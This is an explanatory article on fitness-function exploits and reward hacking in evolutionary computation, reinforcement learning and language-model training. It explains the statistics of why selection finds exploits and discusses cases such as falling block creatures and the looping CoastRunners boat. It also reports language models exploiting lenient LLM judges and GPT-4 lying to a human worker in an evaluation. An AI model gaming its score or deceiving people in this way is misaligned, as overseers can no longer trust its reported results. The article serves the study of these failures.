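# Fitness-function exploits in evolutionary computation and simulated robotics

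## Fitness functions, exploits and how the record was collected

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that imitate natural selection. A program generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, keeps the high scorers as parents, makes altered copies of them, and repeats the cycle many times. Engineers use these methods to design lenses, antennas, circuits, robot gaits and software, and some biologists use them to study evolution itself. The *fitness function* is the rule that assigns each candidate its score. An *exploit* is a candidate that scores high in a way that doesn't serve the experimenter's purpose.

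People who work on reinforcement learning, a related way of training software by trial and error, mostly call exploits "reward hacking". A wider term is "specification gaming", which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies it from a classmate.

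### The evolutionary loop

Suppose an engineer wants a six-legged robot to walk and can test it in a simulator. For a case like this, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) suggests an obvious fitness function, how far the robot gets before it falls, and breeding from the controllers that get farthest. The steps below are the standard ones for a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, as described in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021). The numbers are made up.

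Each controller is a string of 18 numbers, three per leg, which set how far the leg swings, how high it lifts, and when in the stride it moves. The program starts with a population of 100 random strings, which are spread widely over the possible gaits. During evaluation, the simulator runs each controller until the robot falls or ten seconds pass, and the scoring code records the distance. Nearly all of the first hundred collapse or twitch on the spot, but one might lurch forward by 40 centimetres. During selection, the program picks parents, giving controllers that travelled farther a better chance. During variation, it creates children by splicing together the numbers of two parents (crossover) and nudging a few of the results at random (mutation). The children go back to the simulator, and the cycle repeats until a controller reaches a target distance or the program reaches the engineer's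 limit on generations.

A run of 200 generations makes 20,000 trials, and nobody watches them. The engineer sees a curve of rising distances and, at the end, a winner. The loop contains 18 numbers and a distance for each robot, but no description of walking, so a robot that covers the same distance in some other way scores just as well.

Some experiments have no written fitness function. Instead, programs copy themselves inside a computer and compete for processor time, and those that copy themselves fastest spread. Lehman and colleagues compare this to natural selection in the wild, and the robot example to horse breeding. Exploits also occur in these experiments, usually when the experimenter adds a test and the population adapts to it.

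Reinforcement learning usually trains a single agent instead of breeding a population. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards as it goes, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its next action) in small steps to collect more reward over the long run. Vié and colleagues call fitness and reward closely related concepts. For exploits, the two are practically interchangeable, because each method keeps whatever raised the fitness or reward and has no other information about what the experimenter meant. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, imagine a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. It could earn that reward by putting things away or by shoving them under the table.

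### Goal, score and evaluator

People tend to use "the fitness function" to mean three things that don't always match. The *intended goal* is what the experimenter wants, such as a robot that can walk across a real floor. The *written score* is a formula, such as the distance between the start and end positions of the robot's body. The *evaluator* is everything that produces the number in practice, including the scoring code, the simulator, the test data, any instruments, and the computer they all run on.

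*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning that separate the goal from the score. Each environment has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden "performance function" that measures how well the agent did what the designers wanted. Comparing the two reveals any gap between score and goal. Most experimenters don't have this second measure, and often nobody can write one down. Even when somebody can, it may be useless for guiding the search. Dharna and colleagues point out that winning the dungeon game NetHack is easy to detect but so rare that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing.

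A little notation shows where things can go wrong. Write *c* for a candidate, *w(c)* for what happens when it runs in the test world, *m* for the measurement of what happened, and *s* for the scoring rule. The number that reaches selection is

*f(c) = s(m(w(c)))*

An exploit is a candidate for which *f(c)* is high although the intended goal goes unserved. The fault can sit in the rule, the world or the measurement, or the candidate can get at the machinery and change it. That gives four kinds of failure, each with an invented example from the walking robot:

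- A *misstated score* is a rule that rewards something other than the intended goal even when the computer applies it correctly. The rule adds up all movement of the body in any direction, so a robot that rocks back and forth on the spot beats one that crosses the room.
- A *simulator fault* is a place where the simulated world departs from the world it stands for, through a bug, an approximation or a missing rule. The programmer set no limit on motor strength, and the robot clears the hall in one leap that no real motor could power.
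- A *measurement artifact* is a high reading that comes from how, when or where somebody measured, and not from the performance. An overhead camera finds a physical robot by its brightest point, and one gait tilts the shiny back plate so that it throws a spot of light on the far wall.
- *Evaluator tampering* means that the candidate changes the files, memory, timing or code that determine its own score. The controller can write to disk, and it overwrites the stored starting position with one a kilometre further back.

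These categories overlap. The leaping robot's motors had no limit, and the engineer could either add one to the simulator or deduct points for power use. The first repair makes the problem look like a simulator fault and the second like a misstated score, though the robot is the same. Dharna and colleagues, who use a simpler split between flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, call their own boundary fuzzy and sometimes sort a case by the repair its researchers chose. Lehman and colleagues have the same difficulty. Their misspecified fitness functions include a search for low-energy carbon structures that piled every atom onto one point, but the fault was in the physical model that allowed this. A workable tie-breaker is to ask at which step the number first stopped tracking the goal. For the leaping robot that step is *w*, whichever repair the engineer chooses.

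It can also be hard to distinguish an exploit from a good idea. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that had to move without its feet touching the ground, and did so by flipping over and walking on its elbows. They class this as a legitimate solution that went beyond what anyone expected. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the floor. They class this under exploited environments, though they call it similar to the elbow-walker. Both classifications are defensible, because the intended goal exists only in the experimenters' minds. In both cases they had assumed the behaviour was impossible, so they had never decided whether they wanted it.

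### Three collections

For a long time, researchers shared most of what they knew about exploits by word of mouth. To record this knowledge, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the digital evolution community's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and selected from these what they call a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are largely first-hand. The manuscript came out in 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the formal version in spring 2020.

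Lehman and colleagues sort the 32 cases into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, "unintended debugging" (where evolution turned up bugs in software or hardware), solutions that exceeded expectations, and cases where digital evolution converged on something biologists know from nature. Only the first two groups concern exploits. They take up 11 of the 27 headings under which the paper describes cases, though some headings cover several. The other two groups include an evolved table that somebody built and used for nearly two decades, and populations of self-copying programs that developed parasites.

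Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, came to the subject from AI safety. *Specification gaming examples in AI* announces her master list, which merged several existing lists of examples. It covers both evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning agents. She includes a behaviour only if it is clearly a hack, which excludes solutions that are merely poor. The list stays open and anyone can submit examples through a form, so it is closer to a running register than to a curated paper.

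Dharna and colleagues published the third collection in August 2026 as a sequel to the first, widening the scope from evolution to machine learning in general. Ten of its 26 anecdotes come from the public record, such as interviews, blog posts and papers. The collection counts the other 16 as new, including a few that had been partly published before but for which the researchers supplied new details. Again, not all of the anecdotes describe exploits. Four are simply successes at games, including the famous AlphaGo move that professional Go players first took for a mistake, and another is about a language model whose output included a remark that it seemed to be taking a test.

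The organisers of the 2026 collection put out a call for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They posted it on social media and to their own networks, and wrote directly to people they thought had a good story, sometimes because they had heard it over drinks at a conference. They mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. This makes the collection more useful as evidence, because most of its exploits came up in projects that had other aims.

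### The collections as evidence

The three collections show that exploits occur across very different systems. The cases range from block-shaped creatures that Karl Sims bred in 1994 to language models that write code, and they include simulated aircraft brakes, Atari games, physical circuits and automatic program repair. Many are documented in a published paper or a video. Together, they are considerable evidence against assuming that a score is safe because it looks sensible.

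We can't tell from these collections how often exploits occur. A rate needs a count of exploits and a count of runs. The organisers picked stories for their surprise, so they have no proper count of exploits, and nobody sent in the runs where the robot simply learned to walk. If two laboratories each did a thousand runs, and one had three exploits while the other had three hundred, a mailing-list call might well bring in the same two or three best stories from each. Lehman and colleagues write that their anecdotes show how "common and widespread" such surprises are. The anecdotes support "widespread", but "common" rests on the writers' own experience. Dharna and colleagues likewise state that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, which may be true, but 26 chosen stories can't establish how common it is.

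Lehman and colleagues recognized part of the problem and proposed surveying practitioners about how often they encounter surprises, noting that the survey would also rely on self-report. Measuring the actual rate requires an experiment that logs every run. Researchers have since run such experiments with language models.

Selection has also kept exploits out of the record, as well as inflating it. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why exploits stayed out of the literature for so long. First, surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. Second, the exploit was usually irrelevant to the research question or got in its way. Third, authors by convention report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one they ran, and reviewers tend to punish those who do otherwise, so a researcher who lost a month to a simulator bug would fix it and leave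 it out of the paper.

The record also omits exploits that nobody noticed. A somersaulting robot is obvious once someone plays the video, but a candidate that gains four per cent from a rounding error looks just like one that is four per cent better, and it is reported as a result. The record therefore overrepresents blatant and funny exploits relative to subtle ones, which are probably more troublesome for anyone relying on the results.

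The three collections are not independent samples. Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise the 2018 paper, Krakovna kept the list, and all three are authors of the 2026 paper. Some cases appear in more than one collection. The list also grows with publicity. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* reports a number of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention", so a jump in entries may mean only that more people had heard of the list.

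Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was after learning how it came out, can also distort how readers judge these reports. Once they learn that a robot evolved to fall over because falling is fast, the flaw in the score looks obvious and the experimenter looks careless. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this bias, and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is fair, but some of these reports were more than twenty years old when the collection appeared, and the surprise may have been exaggerated a little as the stories were retold at conferences.

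Retelling distorts a story more when the tellers were not there. In 2023, press reports said that the language model GPT-4 had hired a human on its own initiative to get past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites). But Dharna and colleagues, and the log kept by ARC Evals, which ran the test, show that a person operated the browser for the model and that researchers had suggested hiring someone. The model did come up with the lie it told the worker, that it had poor eyesight.

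The better anecdotes describe the repair as well as the exploit, which a bare tally would not. Researchers judged which part of the evaluator had failed, changed it, and ran the search again. Sometimes the behaviour disappeared, which is decent evidence that they had identified the cause. In other cases the next run exploited a different gap, or the same one in another way, which showed that the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. A few dozen such cases are useful for working out how exploits arise, even without knowing the total number of experiments.

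## Why selection finds exploits

To win an evolutionary run, an exploit must appear among the candidates at least once and then outscore the others for long enough to fill the population. Simple arithmetic shows that both can happen easily, even though nothing in the program searches for weaknesses.

### Turning up once

Suppose every candidate has the same small chance *p* of being an exploit, whatever the other candidates are. A single candidate is not an exploit with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* candidates in a row all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that a run contains at least one exploit is therefore

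*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If *p*, the chance that a single evaluation finds the exploit, is one in 100,000, a run of 100,000 evaluations has a 63% chance of finding it. The walking-robot run of 20,000 trials has an 18% chance. A run of 2,500 evaluations, which is typical of some searches where a language model writes the candidates, has a 2.5% chance.

Most evaluators have more than one exploitable flaw, though. If there are fifty exploits, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being found per evaluation, the 2,500-evaluation run finds at least one 71.4% of the time. Fixing one of the fifty lowers that to 70.6%. This is one reason researchers who fixed a fault and ran the search again often found a different exploit.

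The formula's weak point is that it assumes independence, even though children resemble their parents. If a partial version of an exploit already raises fitness a little, selection keeps it, its descendants vary around it, and the chance of reaching the full exploit rises with each generation. If partial versions score badly, the population may never get near the full exploit. The formula works best for all-or-nothing exploits that a single random change could produce.

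### Taking over

Many genetic algorithms choose parents by tournament. To fill each place in the next generation, the program draws two candidates at random and copies the one with the higher score. Let *f* be the share of the population that carries the exploit, and assume that the exploit always wins. A place then goes to an ordinary candidate only if both contestants are ordinary, which has probability (1 − *f*)². The ordinary share is squared every generation, so after *t* generations the exploit's share is

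*1 − (1 − f)^(2^t)*

The exploit starts in one candidate in 1,000 and spreads to 3% of the population after five generations, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. An engineer who samples the population in generation five will probably see nothing odd.

This calculation assumes a large population and no mutation or crossover. In a real population, a single new exploit can miss every tournament by chance. If the program draws pairs at random, about one new exploit in five dies out this way. Many programs prevent this by always copying the current best candidate unchanged. Mutation also slows the takeover by breaking some of the copies. If it breaks a fifth of them every generation, the exploit levels off at 75% of the population, and if it breaks half or more, the exploit can't spread.

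A tournament uses only the order of the scores. An exploit that gains one per cent from a rounding error spreads as fast as one that multiplies the score by a thousand, as long as both win every time. When trials are noisy, a small lead no longer guarantees a win. An exploit that wins 60% of its tournaments against ordinary candidates grows at first by a fifth per generation instead of doubling. Other algorithms choose parents in proportion to their scores, so an exploit with a larger lead spreads faster. One with ten times the usual score goes from one in 1,000 candidates to half the population in three generations.

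### Selecting on error

So far a candidate either was an exploit or wasn't. Many faults in an evaluator are a matter of degree, and selection favours those too. Write each candidate's score as

*S = V + E*

where *V* is its true value, meaning how well it serves the intended goal, and *E* is everything else in the number, such as luck in the trial, a simulator fault or a flaw in the scoring rule. Measure all three from their population averages. If *V* and *E* are independent normal variables with standard deviations σ_V and σ_E, the expected error of a candidate with score *S* is

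*S × σ_E² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)*

Suppose the robots' true walking distances have a standard deviation of 40 centimetres and the errors in their scores have one of 20. Error then accounts for 400 of the total variance of 2,000, so on average a fifth of the winner's lead is error. The best of 100 random robots scores about 112 centimetres above average, of which 90 are real. The best of 10,000 scores about 172 above average, of which 138 are real. The larger search produces a better robot, but it also inflates the winner's score by about 34 centimetres instead of 22.

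Late improvements in a run deserve more suspicion than early ones, because error makes up a growing share of the winner's lead as selection makes the robots more alike. If their true distances come to differ by only 10 centimetres while the errors stay the same, 80% of the winner's lead is error.

Assuming normally distributed errors is also optimistic, because very large errors almost never occur in a normal distribution, but bugs can cause them. Suppose the only error is a collision fault that throws one robot in 10,000 an extra ten metres, regardless of how well it walks. A search of 100 robots will probably miss the fault, and its winner really does walk about 100 centimetres farther than average. A search of 100,000 will contain about ten faulty robots, which beat all the others. The winner is the best walker of those ten. It scores more than ten metres above average but really walks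 only about 60 centimetres farther than average, so the larger search has selected a worse walker.

If the fault always adds exactly ten metres, a much larger search would start to improve the walking again, because it would choose among thousands of faulty robots. This doesn't happen if errors have a heavy tail, meaning that they have no upper limit and the chance of a huge one falls off slowly. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*². Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates then makes the largest error about ten times larger, but raises the best true value by only about half if true values are normally distributed. As the search grows, nearly all extreme scores are due to error, and the winner's expected true value falls back to the population average.

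Decision analysts call a milder version of this problem the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen. With three options of equal value, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error.

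The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the result after a reader's query exposed an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. A search can therefore choose the right candidate and still overestimate how good it is.

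*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to Smith and Winkler and describes an overlapping article that its author co-wrote a year after theirs. Both articles use Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate back towards the value expected beforehand. In the robot example, this multiplies every lead by four fifths, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the same robot wins. The correction would change the winner only if the engineer knew which candidates had less reliable scores.

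*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, is the broader observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people optimize it. Lehman and colleagues apply it to fitness functions, along with the similar Campbell's law. The arithmetic above distinguishes two cases that the law does not. When errors are well behaved, the score overstates quality but remains a useful guide, whereas with heavy-tailed errors it eventually stops being one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in language-model training, where higher reward goes with better answers early on, until the model reaches kinds of output whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

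### Exploits are often the easier solution

The chance *p* in the first calculation depends on how much has to go right. Suppose that a proper gait in the walking-robot example needs each of the controller's 18 numbers to fall in the correct half of its range. Even this loose requirement is met by only one random controller in 262,144. If falling forward in a high-scoring way needs just two numbers in the right tenth of their ranges, one random controller in 100 does it. Evolution can reach a gait gradually, because half-good gaits get partial scores, but the fall is in the population from the first generation, and gaits have to improve before they can outscore it.

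Lehman and colleagues observe, without giving numbers, that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the behaviour the experimenter wanted. In one of their examples, Karl Sims rewarded speed, and his block creatures grew tall and fell over. But searches find the easy exploits first, so recorded exploits are probably simpler than those still undiscovered.

The share of the search space that a solution occupies might affect whether evolution finds it, as an experiment with light-seeking robots illustrates, although the robots' unexpected behaviour was legitimate. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each had two wheels and a simple neural network whose only sensory input was which of its two light sensors received more light. Evolution set four connection weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7, so there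 were 65,536 possible controllers. The classical design, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, steers left or right towards the brighter side. Many runs instead converged on looping, in which the robot always turns the same way and tightens or widens the curve according to the light.

According to Lehman and colleagues, later analysis showed that this kind of spinning fills an extremely large part of the genetic space, while the classical solution needs a delicate balance of weights and fills only a tiny part. But in the original paper, Watson and colleagues list the larger share of the search space as just one of several possible reasons, and say that these hypotheses still need investigation. Looping also seemed to perform better than their best hand-designed controller. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a fast robot with the classical controller often overshot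 before it corrected its heading, while looping worked at higher motor speeds.

So the case doesn't separate how easy a behaviour is to find from how well it scores. Filling a large region of the search space could still plausibly help a behaviour in two ways. Random search is more likely to find it, and its mutated copies are more likely to stay in the region and keep working, so mutation breaks fewer of them in the takeover calculation.

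### Can a score be safe to optimize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a *proxy* reward, the one a program optimizes, could lead it astray from the true reward. Write *J*₁(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward and *J*₂(π) for its total under the proxy. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

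*J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)*

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true score. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since no choice with a higher proxy score leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

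Their main theorem covers policy sets that include every policy that chooses actions at random with adjustable probabilities. For such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally.

A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of these frequencies, and each reward function is a direction in which expected reward rises steadily. If two reward functions point in different directions, then from any point with room around it, some small step raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this, because there is still room for such a step.

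The theorem proves that a bad step exists. It does not give the probability that a search will take that step, and it sets no minimum size for the damage, so a loss of a millionth of a point counts. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a high true reward and a low proxy score makes a pair of reward functions hackable even if no search would reach that policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

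The theorem also doesn't cover every evolutionary run. A genetic algorithm whose controllers are fixed rules, stored in a limited number of bits, searches a finite set of policies. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided the policies don't all behave alike. But their proof constructs this proxy from the true reward, which the experimenter usually can't write down, and it doesn't show that the score already in use is unhackable.

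Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition closer to what an engineer worries about, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares it with the earlier one. Their definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

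### Stronger searches and sudden shifts

A reasonable-looking correlation can break down under a stronger search. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies and mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, stronger agents earned lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

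In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size kept those cars stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway drove faster, but the passengers on the ramp made no progress. The change could not be predicted from the smaller networks' results.

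For most of the proxies, score and true reward were positively correlated, even in agents with bad policies. But a correlation covers only the behaviour an agent already shows, and a stronger agent can move outside that range. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

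The five out of nine isn't a natural rate, because the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed. In Riverraid, one of the other four cases, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more points in the actual game as their networks grew, because they flew better.

Pan and colleagues showed that stronger agents can suddenly exploit a flaw, but not which one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaws a small language model would exploit when trained on mathematics problems. A second language model judged whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 of these patterns, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it, and called the product *exposure*. Multiplying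 exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, much like *N* times *p* in the discovery calculation.

The researchers ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and a loophole took hold in 12 of them. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in only 2. The time a pattern took to take hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule and recorded a new prediction beforehand, which was right three times.

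Exposure didn't predict what happened afterwards. In some runs a second exploit overtook the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often. The training method samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so once the first exploit fills most of the group, only one with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. For the same reason, exploits took hold only on hard problems. On easy ones, most answers in the group were correct and earned the reward anyway, so an exploit had little advantage.

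Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns to get these results. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fell into any of the 14 families, and no loophole took hold within 300 training steps in control runs without planting. In the main runs, the planted strings replaced about a quarter of the examples in a preliminary round of training, but six smaller runs with 3% to 3.8% planted also matched the predictions. The method ranks loopholes that somebody has already listed and that the model occasionally produces, so it can't identify one that nobody has thought of.

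## Scores that can be met without the intended behaviour

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity, a floor and friction. Each creature's body evolved along with the small neural network that drove its joints. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like crawling. According to Lehman and colleagues, he scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, and the early winners were tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving a little longer. This behaviour didn't depend on a simulator error, because a real tower of blocks would also have fallen.

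### Speed from falling

The simplest such creature is a uniform rod of height *h* that stands on end and pivots at its base. Its centre of mass starts *h*/2 above the base and finishes *h*/2 to one side of it. If the score is the sideways distance covered by the centre of mass divided by the ten seconds of the trial, the fall earns

*(h/2) / 10 = h/20*

in metres per second, with *h* in metres. A ten-metre rod scores 0.5 metres per second without a single working joint. To match it, a creature one metre long would have to crawl five times its own length, which takes several joints moving in a suitable rhythm.

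The fall also fits easily within the ten-second trial. Under Earth's gravity, a ten-metre rod that starts one degree off vertical hits the floor after about 4.3 seconds. The time grows only with the square root of the height, so the rod could be more than fifty metres tall and still land in time. Evolution can reach tall bodies gradually, since each extra metre of height adds the same amount to the score. Sims usually kept the best fifth of 300 creatures in each generation, so a crawler that covers half a metre would soon be eliminated from a population of four-metre towers that each cover two metres.

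Sims fixed this by first running the simulation with no friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. The rod is then already lying on the floor when scoring starts, so its height no longer adds to its score. A settled creature can still push itself up and topple forwards, but it has to use its own muscles to rise, and a creature that does this repeatedly is moving itself along. With this change, Sims got creatures that shuffled, hopped, crawled like inchworms or walked on leg-like appendages.

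Sims protected his other scores in similar ways. For swimming, he measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so that going in circles earned little. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so that one initial push wasn't enough. In another experiment, pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube, and toppling onto it was an obvious way to win. Sims again let the bodies settle first, and he started each creature behind a slanted plane that forced taller ones to begin farther from the cube.

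### Two rules for jumping

Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, evolved creatures modelled on Sims's for four tasks, including jumping. Lehman and colleagues describe two scoring rules he tried for jumping, both of which went wrong.

The first rule scored the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. It mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, as Krčah wanted, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. The score added the height of the centre of gravity at rest to the height of the jump, so a creature could raise its score by being taller. If weight was evenly spread, the 15-centimetre jumper scored roughly 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 centimetres. A motionless 29-centimetre tower would get the same score, and a taller one would score higher.

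Krčah's creatures could also keep raising the sum by growing taller, but probably not by jumping higher, if their muscles were similar to those in Sims's system. There, a muscle's maximum strength was proportional to the cross-section of the parts it joined, and weight was proportional to volume. Doubling every dimension of a creature gives its muscles four times the force over twice the distance, so eight times the energy, but the creature also weighs eight times as much and jumps no higher.

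Under Krčah's second rule, a creature's score was the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing. But some of the new winners were again extremely tall, and they seemed to jump nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot up into the air. The foot was the block being scored, so a longer pole gave a higher score.

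Sims had used an almost identically worded rule for jumping, the maximum height of the creature's lowest part, but his rule redetermines the lowest part at every moment. When the pole is upside down, its head is on the floor, so the head is the lowest part and the score is zero. This rule closes both of Krčah's loopholes. Some of Sims's own jumpers still got into the air through a bug in the collision code, which no wording of the rule would have prevented.

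A patched fitness function needs as much checking as the original. Krčah's patch stopped rewarding standing tall but started rewarding turning upside down. An experimenter who checks only whether the old exploit still works will find that it doesn't and conclude that the problem is solved.

Someone who saw only the scores would not have noticed either exploit. Krčah compared algorithms by how many evaluations they needed to reach a winning score, and counted a run as a failure if it had no winner after 30,000 evaluations. By that measure, an algorithm that quickly found a tall enough tower would look better.

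### What experts leave unsaid

Sims and Krčah could see that something was wrong as soon as they watched a creature move. In technical fields, it can take an expert to notice a problem, and the condition missing from the fitness function may be one that experts never bother to write down.

Lehman and colleagues describe how Christian Gagné and his co-workers used evolution to design a lens system of the kind found in cameras and telescopes. Another optimization method had already identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met all the formal requirements, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

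Nobody had set a maximum thickness, presumably because no optical designer would draw such a lens. A single upper limit would close this gap. But the evolved design had gained its factor-of-two advantage outside the range of lenses that anyone would build, so the comparison gave little idea of how well evolution would do within that range.

The second example is harder to repair. Geophysicists set off controlled explosions and record the echoes to try to work out what lies underground. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues used evolution to search for underground layouts that would explain the recordings. Their fitness function, a standard criterion in the field, was based on how well the waves line up. The evolved layouts scored very highly, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. An expert rejected them as layouts that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" would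 accept.

A simplified calculation shows how a program can score well while getting the geology wrong. An echo from a boundary 2 kilometres down, beneath rock that carries sound at 2 kilometres per second, returns after two seconds. So does an echo from 3 kilometres down if the rock carries sound at 3 kilometres per second. Recordings from several places rule out many of the alternatives, but a program that can put any rock anywhere still has many ways to match the recordings.

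Geologists can use the same criterion safely because their training leads them to exclude implausible layouts, such as the piles of rocks, before anyone calculates a score. Evolution proposes layouts without this screening. An expert can reject a bad layout at a glance, but it's much harder to write a formula for what natural rock looks like. The researchers could instead restrict what the program can propose, for example to stacks of continuous layers. That would remove the rock piles but might also exclude real, unusual formations.

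### Points that can be earned again and again

Reinforcement learning agents exploit faulty scores too. In three well-known cases from games, the score paid for an event that the agent could repeat.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the CoastRunners case. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

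In a boat-racing game, the trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. In a table of benchmark results, it would have appeared to race better than people. But the human players were presumably trying to win the race, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent was better at racing.

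Given enough time, a boat circling the lagoon outscores one that follows the normal route. Suppose each target is worth one point and the normal route passes *N* of them once each. The racer's total then stops at *N*, while the circling boat earns 3 points per lap and overtakes the racer after *N*/3 laps. Moving the targets or stopping them from reappearing would remove the exploit without changing what a target is worth. Dharna and colleagues make the similar point that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the environment it operates in.

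DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain the trouble with *shaping rewards*, which are rewards for intermediate steps towards a goal. They can change which behaviour is best, unless they are "potential-based". To build a reward of this type, the designer gives every state *s* of the game a number Φ(*s*), such as the boat's distance along the course, and pays the agent the change in that number at each step:

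*Φ(s′) − Φ(s)*

Here *s′* is the state after the step. If later rewards are discounted, the first term is multiplied by the same discount factor. The boat gains reward when it moves forward and loses the same amount when it moves back, so a full circle earns no net reward. DeepMind describes the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward given to the agent, but OpenAI says they were the game's own score. The researchers' mistake was to use a scoring rule written for human players, who know they are in a race.

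The second case is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. To give the agents frequent feedback, the designers added a reward for any damage to an enemy's hit points or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, slowly regain their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare these units when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to recover, and shoot the shields down again.

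If an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and agents earn one point of reward per point of damage, killing it at once earns 150. Letting the shields recover four times before killing it earns 350. The agents can do this and still win, as long as they kill the enemy before time runs out. The potential-based remedy would set Φ to minus the sum of the enemy's remaining health and shields. For each shield point that grew back, the agents would then lose the reward they had earned by removing it.

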